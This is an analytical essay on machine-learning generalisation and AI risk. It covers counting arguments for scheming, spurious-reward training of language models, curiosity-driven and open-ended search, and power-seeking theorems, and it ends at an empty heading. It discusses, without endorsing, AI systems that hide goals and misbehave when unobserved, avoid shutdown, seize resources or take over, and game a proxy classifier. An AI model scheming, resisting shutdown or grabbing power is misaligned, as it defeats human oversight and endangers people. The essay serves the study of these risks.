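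Guess and check is infeasible for large training sets. If a randomly drawn network has an even chance of getting each example right, finding one that fits ten examples takes about 1,000 draws, and finding one that fits a hundred takes about 10^30. Experiments that use this method are therefore limited to small problems, and they don't show how much gradient descent adds in large ones.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random drawing can work for large networks in principle, assuming a much smaller network could also explain the data. One can build the small network into the large one by giving some neurons roughly the small network's weights and keeping the rest switched off. The connections out of the switched-off neurons can then have any weight, because nothing passes along them. If the small network is 10 neurons wide and the large one 1,000, about 99% of the weights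 between neighbouring layers are free. A huge volume of the large network's settings therefore matches a single small network. With enough data, this volume is far larger than the volume of settings that fit the examples but do badly on new ones.

They also show how much data is enough. Apart from a constant and some logarithms, the error on new cases is at most about wdWD/n, where w and d are the small network's width and depth, W and D are the large network's, and n is the number of examples. If the small network is 10 neurons wide and 2 layers deep and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, wdWD is 200,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. This limit depends largely on the size of the smallest network that explains the data, so making the large network bigger does relatively little harm.

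The proof builds on work by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), who restricted the weights to a fixed list of values. Madhow and Wang allow any value within a range, and they allow some of the training answers to be wrong. The guarantee for wrong answers is weak because its error bound grows with the width of the network. At a width of 1,000, it guarantees nothing once about one answer in a thousand is wrong. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their learner is infeasible to run, but it is useful because it adds no bias of its own, so any generalisation must come from the design of the network.

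These results are good evidence against the idea that a network that fits its examples will typically do something arbitrary with new ones. But the theorem only covers new cases that come from the same source as the training cases. If no training example has both sensors on, a fire alarm can pass every test drawn from that source and still be useless in a fire. Much of the worry about AI is about situations that developers could not or did not include in training, such as a system having much more power than before.

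### Which goals are simple?

A simplicity bias might favour schemers. Nearly any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could select the simplest one, whereas a model that pursues what its developers want may need a complicated goal. Carlsmith complains that people who argue this way are often vague about what they mean by simplicity. Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses the number of weights the network needs to encode it, because weights saved on the goal could help the model score better elsewhere. The choice matters because a goal that is short in one language may be long in another. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring short explanations also fails to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

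Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks count against scheming. Networks favour functions whose output changes little in response to small changes in input, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. One participant in the discussion replied that the argument for scheming is about AIs that can already plan and deceive, so training has already overcome any bias against those abilities, and the remaining question is what the AI would use them for. This is a fair reply about a very capable AI, but it limits the argument for scheming to systems with those abilities, and it doesn't show how likely training is to give them a hidden goal.

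Belrose and Pope also question whether there are goals to count. Counting goals makes most sense if an AI has a general planner and a separate slot into which training can put any goal. They think networks are more likely to learn a collection of habits, which people may then describe as a goal. Even an explicit score inside a system may not work as its goal. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the model proposes an enormous number of plans, they expect the planner to pick one that fools the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never start the surgery, rather than one that involves blackmailing the administrators.

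This argument against scheming is fairly persuasive for systems built from such parts, but it gives less reassurance that patients will be treated. The lawsuit score doesn't measure whether anyone is treated, and a strong search found a plan in which nobody is. A system can neglect unspecified attributes without having a hidden goal, or any goal in the sense that Belrose and Pope reject.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives some idea of which goals training produces when several fit the examples. They trained a program to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. Astronomically many strange behaviours would also have fitted the new examples, so someone who only counted possible programs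 would have expected the change to achieve nothing useful. Instead, training produced a different simple behaviour that people could easily name. But somebody first had to notice that going right had always led to the coin in training.

The counting argument still supports a weaker claim than its original conclusion. Fitting the training examples doesn't show that a system will behave as intended elsewhere, and when several simple behaviours fit equally well, designers have no general reason to expect the one they want. Carlsmith's hazy counting argument reasonably expresses that uncertainty, but it can't establish that an unintended goal is nearly certain, because neither he nor his critics can say how probable training makes each goal.

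### Rules without a readable plan

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024), Wolfram asks how little structure a system needs to learn. He writes that engineers know a great deal about building neural networks but that nobody really knows why they work. He replaces them with much simpler systems, such as cellular automata, and uses random mutations to find rules that do a task. The resulting rules work, but not by a plan that a person can understand. According to his publisher, Wolfram Media, he concludes that machine learning relies on the natural complexity of the computational universe rather than on carefully engineered structures.

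This supports his view that useful behaviour is common enough to find by sampling. It also supports the first premise of the counting argument, since nothing in particular steers a search that keeps whatever works towards the method a person would have used. The elementary automata can illustrate the separate question of what such a rule does outside its training cases.

Suppose the task is to reproduce the first three rows that rule 30 produces below a single black cell: 111, 11001 and 1101111. The first row fixes four of the rule's eight entries, which leaves 16 rules that fit. The second row fixes three more, which leaves two. The third row uses only entries that are already fixed, so it adds nothing. The remaining entry, for a white cell between two black ones, is 0 in rule 30 and 1 in rule 62. Both rules pass the test perfectly and then differ in the next row:

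| Step | Rule 30 | Rule 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1101111 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 110110001 |

If a search arrived at rule 62, nothing would move it to another rule. The example also shows why learning from a few cases can work. The same eight entries produce every row, so two short rows rule out all but two of the 256 rules. A large network also uses the same weights in many different cases. But if training never uses some part of a rule, chance or the search's biases determine what that part does. This is harder to deal with when there is no readable plan, because nobody can inspect the rule to see which parts the examples failed to test.

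Engineers have the same problem with much larger systems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines models that perform equally well in testing but behave differently in use. It attributes this to underspecification, meaning that the data, network design and training procedure together don't determine which of these models training produces.

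Suppose a company trains two networks to detect eye disease, using the same scans but different random starting weights. Both get 95% of the test scans right. A clinic then buys a different camera, and one network still gets 94% right while the other drops to 80%. The company couldn't have used its test to choose between them, because the test contained no scans from the new camera. It could add some, but that would mean specifying one more requirement, which it could only do after thinking of cameras. Networks can therefore generalise very well by the measure used in guess and check experiments and still differ in ways that matter to patients.

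### When the reward is a coin toss

Language models provide an extreme case where the reward leaves out everything. In one common way of training them to do mathematics, a model writes several answers to each problem and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it.

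In 2025, Shao and colleagues replaced these rewards with worthless ones. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), they were the first to show that models such as Qwen2.5-Math, a language model specialised for mathematics, could improve substantially even with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which follows their set-up, describes three kinds of worthless reward. The first kind gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with even odds in these experiments. The second kind rewards only wrong answers. The third kind rewards answers that match a wrong answer the model gives most often.

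When a coin toss decides the reward, right and wrong answers are equally likely to score above the average, so any improvement must come from what the model could already do and from side effects of the training procedure. Any improvement from rewarding wrong answers is stranger still, because those rewards push the model away from right ones.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines one such side effect. The procedure limits how much it rewards a change in each token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its ceiling at 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible. The limit therefore affects rare and common tokens differently, so the effects of random rewards need not cancel out. The study finds that updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, which is how widely it spreads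 probability over possible continuations.

A change in entropy can look like learning. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and each of two wrong answers 20% of the time. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, its score on that problem rises from 60% to 100%. If it instead starts out giving the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the same change lowers its score from 30% to zero. In both cases the reward carries no information about which answer is right, so whether the model improves depends on what it already tended to answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also warns that low entropy can go with poor solutions and cannot replace a genuine reward.

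Critics suspect that these models already had some of the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this area to contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes the gains to memorised shortcuts and tries to locate them in particular layers of the network. It treats questions that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes part of what it sets out to explain, since a model could also start getting a question right for other reasons. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that none of its own training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. If the list is complete, contamination through those datasets is less likely, but the test problems themselves could still have leaked.

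Whichever explanation is right, the improvement is evidence about Qwen2.5-Math and the training procedure, and there is no reason to expect the same from a model with different learned tendencies. Ordinary rewards also leave some behaviour unspecified. For example, a program that checks only the final number gives no direct signal about whether the working above it is honest or readable. The model's earlier training largely determines those qualities, unless dishonest or unreadable working produces more correct answers, in which case the reward selects for it.

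## Whether a search can find what interests people without being told

Qwen2.5-Math could improve when trained on worthless rewards because it had already learned so much from people. Cellular automata and random strings of code contain nothing learned from people, so they are a cleaner test of what a search can find by itself. If such a search turns up something interesting, that may be due to the score, the way researchers set up the system, or whoever picked out the good results. Wolfram's mining needs a person to state a purpose first, but other researchers have tried to search without a stated purpose.

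### Searching for variety

In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Lenia is a smoother version in which a cell can have any value between 0 and 1. Depending on the settings, the grid goes blank, fills with texture, or produces compact blobs that look like microscopic animals.

People used to find these animals by adjusting the settings by hand and watching. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer, 2019) automated the process. The program ran 5,000 experiments, the first 1,000 with random settings, and summarised each final pattern as a short list of numbers. It then repeatedly picked a random list as a target, found the earlier experiment whose result came closest, and ran that experiment again with slightly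 altered settings. Nobody told the program which patterns were good. The random targets pushed it towards patterns that varied in whatever the numbers measured.

The choice of numbers therefore matters a great deal. A program that only counts active cells would treat a ring and a solid disc with the same number of them as the same discovery. One version of the search used five hand-chosen features, such as total activity and asymmetry. Another used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each picture into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. A third used the same kind of network with random, untrained weights.

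The autoencoder version found a greater variety of animals than the hand-chosen features did, and about as great a variety of other patterns. The untrained network did no better than choosing settings at random. Reinke and colleagues think the autoencoder search favoured animals because of a quirk in how such networks compress pictures. The networks blur fine detail and mostly record overall shape. Animals differ from one another in shape, whereas the other patterns tend to fill the grid and differ in texture.

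This is fairly good evidence that a search can find what people like without examples of it. Reinke and colleagues also trained an autoencoder in advance on 558 patterns, half of them animals that a human expert had found. This autoencoder did no better than one that learned only from patterns found during the search.

People still set the standard in other ways. The researchers defined an animal as a connected patch that doesn't wrap around the grid and contains at least 80% of the activity. They also gave the search smooth starting shapes, because random dots mostly grew into patterns that covered the whole grid. And they chose how to measure variety: they described each pattern by 13 numbers, divided each number's range into seven parts, and counted how many of the resulting roughly 97 billion boxes a search reached. Eight of the 13 numbers came from another autoencoder, which may have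 favoured the searches that used one, although the other five were the hand-chosen features. If the researchers had counted different settings instead of different outcomes, purely random search would have scored highest.

### Curiosity and the noisy screen

Another approach rewards surprise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, without telling them the score. Each agent had a network that predicted what would happen after its next action, and the agent earned more reward for larger prediction errors. In the general form of this method, the reward is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to what actually happened. Burda and colleagues used a simpler version, the squared difference between the predicted and actual summaries of the next screen.

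These agents often played quite well. Agents using summaries from a network trained to recognise the effects of their own actions outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. Summaries from an untrained network had been useless in Lenia, but agents using them beat random play in 70% of the Atari games. Beating random play is a low bar, but with enough computing power a curious agent also got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. and defeated bosses.

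Burda and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies partly in how people design games. Designers keep players interested by putting new scenery and enemies further on, so an agent that seeks surprises also makes progress, even though nobody told it what players enjoy. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit earns points and leaves a more complicated arrangement of bricks, which is harder to predict.

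An agent driven by curiosity does not always do what a game rewards. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the agent could do worse than random play, either because the points had little to do with what surprised it or because it explored badly. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, they learned to keep the ball going instead of trying to win, and the rallies became so long that the game software began to malfunction.

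A more basic problem is that an agent rewarded for surprise can keep collecting reward from randomness. Suppose the agent opens a door for the first time, and its network had given the room behind it a one-in-eight chance. The surprise earns it 3 bits of reward. After several visits the network predicts the room almost perfectly, so the reward falls to nearly zero and the agent has a reason to go elsewhere. Now suppose the agent finds a television that switches to one of eight channels at random whenever it presses a button. Even a perfect predictor can only give each channel a one-in-eight chance, so every press earns 3 bits and the reward never falls.

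Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze with nine rooms, where the agent earned a reward for reaching the last room as well as for surprise. Without a television in the maze, curiosity helped a great deal, since agents rewarded only for reaching the last room never found it. Adding a noisy television whose channel the agent could change slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the last room consistently.

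A process that isn't random can also have this effect if the agent's network can't predict it. Rule 30's centre column is probably an example. An agent rewarded for surprise could watch it indefinitely, but most people would lose interest in something that looks like a series of coin tosses. If many simple programs behave like rule 30, surprise alone is a poor guide to which ones people would want to look at.

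### Asking a model that learned from people

A search can also borrow its standard from a model trained on human material. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP gives similar representations to a picture and a caption that fits it. Their method, called ASAL, uses these representations in three ways:

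- **Matching a description:** it looks for a system whose picture fits a phrase such as "a caterpillar".
- **Lasting novelty:** it looks for a system whose pictures keep differing from all its own earlier pictures.
- **Variety:** it collects systems whose pictures differ as much as possible from one another.

The first is much like Wolfram's mining, but uses a caption instead of the exact test. In a system of coloured particles that attract and repel one another, the search found caterpillars only when there were at least 1,000 particles. Asking for "one cell" followed by "two cells" produced a rule under which a cell copies itself.

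To search for lasting novelty, Kumar and colleagues tried all 262,144 automata of the same general kind as the Game of Life. There are that many because each rule consists of 18 yes/no choices, which determine whether a live cell survives and whether a dead cell comes alive for each number of live neighbours from zero to eight. At several moments in each run, they compared the picture with the most similar earlier one, and they ranked the rules from lowest average similarity to highest. The Game of Life came in the top 5%. This is encouraging because people had singled it out long before CLIP existed, but the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules. The ranking narrows the search for interesting rules without showing that most of the others near the top would interest anyone.

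To see how much CLIP contributed, Kumar and colleagues repeated the search for variety with two substitutes. DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, seemed almost as good, and comparing raw pixels was clearly worse. They judged the results by eye, so the small difference between the two networks means little. If DINOv2 is nearly as good, the borrowed standard depends less on words than one might expect. It could come from the pictures people choose to take, or from something more general about how trained networks represent shapes, and the comparison doesn't show which. The search in Lenia also had further human help, because it started near a pattern that a person had already found.

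*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to decide which tasks an agent should practise. A common method chooses tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since the agent learns little from tasks it has mastered or can't do at all. But an agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood can go on to collect three, then four, and make measurable progress without learning much.

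Zhang and colleagues tested their remedy in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They took 15 tasks from the game, such as collecting wood and making tools, and called them interesting. They added 90 boring ones, which repeated the same tasks up to ten times, and 1,023 that the agent would always fail. The language model GPT-3 received a description of the game, a list of what the agent could already do and some examples of choosing interesting tasks. It then labelled the remaining tasks as interesting or boring, and the program multiplied the chance of practising a boring one by 0.001. If all 105 possible tasks offered equal progress, the boring ones would take up 86% of the practice without this step and about 0.6% with it.

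| Basis for choosing tasks | Possible tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4 | 3 |
| Changing success rate | 55 | 9 |
| Changing success rate and GPT-3's labels | 82 | 14 |

These figures are medians over ten runs, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least a fifth of the time. The labels helped with boring tasks too, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect five pieces. So a human sense of what is worth learning helped the agent even on a measure that counted every task it could learn.

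The experiment gives less evidence that GPT-3 can judge what interests people. Its labels worked nearly as well as perfectly accurate ones, but a label counted as accurate if it matched the researchers' view that doing the same thing nine times is dull. GPT-3 also coped with tasks that combined two others or reworded them. Crafter is another game that people designed, and its simple tools lead to better ones, so practising different things naturally leads to progress.

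A harder version, set in a simulated kitchen, had no fixed list of tasks. Instead, GPT-4 proposed them, such as slicing a potato, and wrote code to check whether the agent had done them. The agent learned more tasks this way than when the program assembled tasks at random. But the random tasks included long sequences of unrelated steps, and most were too difficult, so the advantage may have come largely from GPT-4 suggesting easier tasks.

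### Choosing the next target

In later systems, models do more of the work. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has a model write new tasks as code and compares each one with the most similar tasks in an archive to check that it is still interesting. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model to ASAL that proposes each new target based on what the simulation has done so far. ASAL then searches for that target. A person no longer has to write each description, but the proposals come from a model trained on human material.

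Such a model may be a poor judge of things unlike those it learned from. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared how interesting people and language models found mathematics problems. Models that agreed more with people about human-written problems did not agree significantly more with them about problems written by language models. The study covered only about a dozen models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a search that goes beyond familiar examples needs a model that also agrees with people about unfamiliar ones, and agreement on familiar examples doesn't establish that.

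*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) also objects that what helps a person learn may not help an artificial learner. For example, someone who has seen a thousand photographs of streets learns little from another, while a network may still be improving. The paper suggests that people and machines might eventually share an idea of what is interesting, but says researchers can't assume today's language models already have it. If the objection is right, OMNI's success in Crafter may depend on people and the agent having similar things to learn there.

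### Programs that copy themselves

The best case that a search can find what interests people without a specified standard comes from an experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), which used no score and started with random bytes. Earlier work on self-copying programs had often started with a self-copying program that a person wrote. Thomas Ray did this in a system called Tierra, where the copies mutated and some became parasites (*Self-replication and Computational Universality*, 2025).

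Their main system contains 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The others do nothing when run, though they can serve as data. In each round the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result and splits it in two again. Because programs and data share the same bytes, a program can overwrite itself or its partner. In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. They spread without any reward for copying, because a program that writes itself over its partner leaves two programs that can each copy themselves again.

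Self-copying programs also arose with the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor, where one generation of copiers replaced another and some coexisted. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of runs. The shortest self-copying program that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in SUBLEQ takes 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance. They also saw none in a variant where 25 bytes are enough.

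They concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Later work by some of the same researchers has weakened this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that repeatedly runs a program through five generations and checks how many of its bytes survive. This let them count how many programs they had to test, on average, before the first self-copier appeared.

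| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| Programs interacting | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction was better than uniformly random bytes but much worse than random bytes in well-chosen proportions. Its role was to let copiers spread. The last row also shows how much a little human knowledge helps. The researchers added the value 64 because each program is 64 bytes long, so two pointers 64 places apart start at matching positions in the two programs. The two adjustments together made the search about 300 times faster than it was with uniformly random bytes, and the second required knowing what to look for.

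Copying arose without anyone specifying it, and it spreads regardless of what people think of it. The first study detected a takeover mainly by compressing all the programs together, because thousands of near-identical programs compress to a much smaller size than random ones. The test doesn't depend on a definition of life, so the change is real and striking by a fairly neutral measure.

But people chose where to look and what to report. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put programs in the language Forth on one long tape, two sets of instructions produced no copiers, and the researchers studied a third that did. On a long tape in their main language, trivial copiers took over at first, so the researchers changed a starting position to allow more elaborate ones. These choices make sense for studying how life might begin, and the paper reports them openly, but they show that the researchers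 already had an idea of what would be worth finding. Someone with no prior interest in life might see a takeover as just a sudden drop in file size.

Behaviour that interests people can arise when nobody asks for it, as the copiers show. But picking it out from everything else seems to need some standard connected with people, whether in the design of a game, a model's training data or the researchers' judgement. Lenia is a partial exception, since some of the selection there came from the compression quirk.

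### Fascinating and harmful

In the experiment, the self-copying program overwrote random bytes that nobody needed. One that spread through a hospital's computers would also fascinate the same researchers, but it could kill patients. None of these studies involved people whom the results could help or harm, so they could not test whether the searches would protect anyone.

Things that matter a great deal to people can be dull. To simplify Crafter, Zhang and colleagues removed the need to eat and fend off enemies, and left sleeping off the list of interesting tasks. These choices were reasonable for a study of learning skills, but a system that chose activities for people by the same standard would have little reason to include sleep.

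Burda and colleagues rewarded agents for encountering what they could not predict, and deliberately gave them no signal that a game had ended. Dying was just another event, but the agents still learned to avoid it, because it sent them back to the beginning, which they had seen many times and could predict. In a game that showed a new and elaborate scene after every death, the same reward would encourage them to die.

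## Whether behaviour that ignores people also harms them

Most of what happens in nature, such as dunes drifting across deserts or moss spreading over rocks, has nothing to do with people and does them no harm. An AI system whose goals had nothing to do with people might be just as harmless, or it might kill everyone. Wolfram and Yudkowsky argued about this for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024.

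### Shells and asteroids

According to the episode description for MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, mainly because alignment is hard and AI systems may develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram accepted that there could be risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily become goal-directed in the way Yudkowsky fears.

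In the blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), one listener calls much of the early conversation tangential but thinks the two men found common ground by the fourth hour. Another had the impression that Wolfram pictured possible goals as something like the set of all possible mollusc shells, each of which turns out to have some role in its environment. By this listener's account, Yudkowsky thinks nearly any goal becomes lethal if a sufficiently intelligent system pursues it. The newsletter *ai 90 the wall*, whose writer relied on someone else's running notes instead of the recording, attributes a similar thought to Wolfram, that if people just let computation run, "most of those things will be things humans don't care about", as in nature.

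The comparison with shells is reassuring partly because no mollusc can change the sea much. Each competes with many others for food, and a species that takes too much soon runs into limits. Wolfram's picture therefore suits a world with many AI systems of roughly equal power. It is much less reassuring if one system could overpower all the others, as Yudkowsky expects.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects to the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would talk about "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth (MIRI, 2025). An asteroid could kill everyone without having any goal, so a system without goals isn't necessarily safe. But an asteroid would hit Earth only by bad luck, and it wouldn't steer back if people pushed it off course. A system that could plan and needed something people had would look for another way to get it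 if people blocked its first attempt.

### What planning adds

A system plans if it predicts the results of different actions and chooses between them by how well the results serve a goal. Wolfram and Yudkowsky apparently discussed whether water wants to flow downhill. Water reliably reaches the bottom of a valley, but unlike a hiker, it never climbs a ridge to reach a deeper valley on the other side.

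In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*, Wolfram writes that the weather "really does have a mind of its own", because he thinks its computations are as sophisticated as a brain's. Even if he is right, a hurricane doesn't change direction to get around a sea wall. The sophistication of a computation is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. It matters more whether the system will work around the precautions people take.

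A program picked at random is very unlikely to plan anything, though the exact probability depends on how it is picked. That probability matters little, because developers look for planning on purpose. As the philosopher Tarsney (2025) describes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, they can turn a language model into an agent by placing it inside a larger program. A user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and the program carries it out and revises it as results come in. Such systems could replace much human labour, so companies have strong reasons to build them.

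Planning can also make a harmless activity dangerous. Wolfram expects that there will always be more computations to do, although people may not care about them. A computer that works through a few of them uses some electricity and harms nobody. A planner whose goal is to complete as many as possible would have reasons to get more electricity and computers, and to stop anyone from switching them off.

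### Goals that need the same things

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give an agent reasons to seek the same means. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom are its best-known advocates. These means usually include staying in operation, keeping its present goals, gathering information and acquiring resources. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example is a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture.

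Neither machine needs to dislike people. The one working on the conjecture harms them because it needs the same planet they do, much as the road budget ruined the town's schools in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A goal that has nothing to do with people can therefore be dangerous if the agent can benefit from resources people need and is able to take them.

Writers on the subject often group these means as power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised the idea and proved part of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

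### Six ways to reward a robot

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. The researchers vary the rewards, keep everything else fixed, and look at which actions are optimal.

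They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

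Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. With ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11.

Having more options is thus worth more on average, but we can't yet infer what an agent with a particular goal will do. To work this out, Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider all the ways of assigning them to the states. For example, a household robot might be able to switch itself off for good, stay in the kitchen or stay in the garden. The rewards to assign to these three states are 5, 3 and 1.

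| Reward for being off | Reward for the kitchen | Reward for the garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Off |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | Off |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Kitchen |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | Garden |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Garden |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. The proof relies on a symmetry. A switched-off robot remains in one state forever, and a robot that stays on can do the same in a different state. So if being off is best, swapping its reward with the kitchen's always produces a case in which the kitchen is best. This pairs the first row with the third and the second with the fourth. Being off can therefore be best in at most half of the cases, whatever the three rewards are, and the garden reduces its share further. If there were 1,000 other places to stay, all with different rewards, being off would be best in one case out of 1,001.

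The general theorem covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up where they have more lasting options, so they tend to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, which stays frozen on its final screen after a ghost kills the player. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

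Optimal agents do not always seek more power. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is best for only a third of reward functions. A road map with three destinations can produce the same numbers. One road leads to a village from which the agent can reach A or B. The other leads to a junction from which it can reach C or go on to the village. The agent can reach all three destinations from the junction, but an agent that prefers to arrive sooner goes there only if it wants C.

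### From useful to catastrophic

The theorem counts ways of assigning rewards, but developers don't assign rewards at random. Someone who designs a robotic lawnmower can give it a high reward for being off once the grass is short. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments are likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, though they add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. As with the counting argument about programs, the number of possible rewards doesn't determine which ones training will produce.

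Turner and colleagues' analysis also describes optimal policies in a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. The researchers expect their main conclusions to hold beyond these conditions but leave the proof to future work.

Power in this sense is not necessarily power over people. If a robot has to cross a room with a vase in it, the same reasoning suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Keeping options open can therefore protect things people care about. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they say nobody yet has a formal understanding of when power-seeking takes power away from others.

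The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that this gap is wide. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal realisation:** certain things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

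Someone can accept that money would help them achieve many of their goals and still not be willing to rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money and some influence, but very few want to rule the world. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show both that an AI would find power useful and that it would care very little about what happened to people when it took power.

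Thorstad's example of not robbing banks is a good objection to anyone who treats instrumental convergence as a complete argument. However, he refrains because he has scruples, and a system that maximises a single proxy objective has none unless the objective includes them. So he and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about what values training will produce. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. He expects goals to generalise better as systems become more capable and learn from more varied situations, and he says that no known case of a goal generalising badly comes close to what the catastrophe requires.

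He also reports asking the language model GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and said this would cause unnecessary harm. The exchange shows that the model recognised a limit on harm that the instruction left out. It is weak evidence of how the model would act, because the model had no laboratory, no real task to complete and no objective that the tumours would have advanced.

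Thorstad describes two ways in which an AI's values could be bad enough for a catastrophe. It might hardly mind disempowering people, or it might mind but value something else so much that a large enough gain would outweigh its reluctance. Suppose an AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 points and each widget as a gain of one. It would not take over to gain 900 widgets, but it would to gain 10,000. Good behaviour when it had little to gain from taking over would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave when it had more to gain, even if its values stayed the same. Capping the total value it places on widgets below 1,000 points would prevent this.

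Tarsney reaches a conclusion between Thorstad's and Yudkowsky's. He considers the earlier theorems too narrow, partly because they assume an agent's goal is a sum of separate rewards over time. His model allows any ranking of final outcomes, and it represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a random ranking that favours no outcome in advance. It still assumes the agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

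He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but the claim often predicts little. Many pairs of options can't be ranked by power until we know what the agent wants. For example, a large sum of money and a government's trust are both forms of power, and an agent would choose between them according to its plans.

The prediction of instrumental convergence becomes stronger as an agent gets closer to absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favourite, whatever that was, so no other position could be better for it. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about a system with a good chance of taking over completely, and much less informative about one choosing between two modest advantages. Yudkowsky mostly has the first kind of system in mind, whereas Wolfram's shells resemble the second.

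### Patterns outside the score

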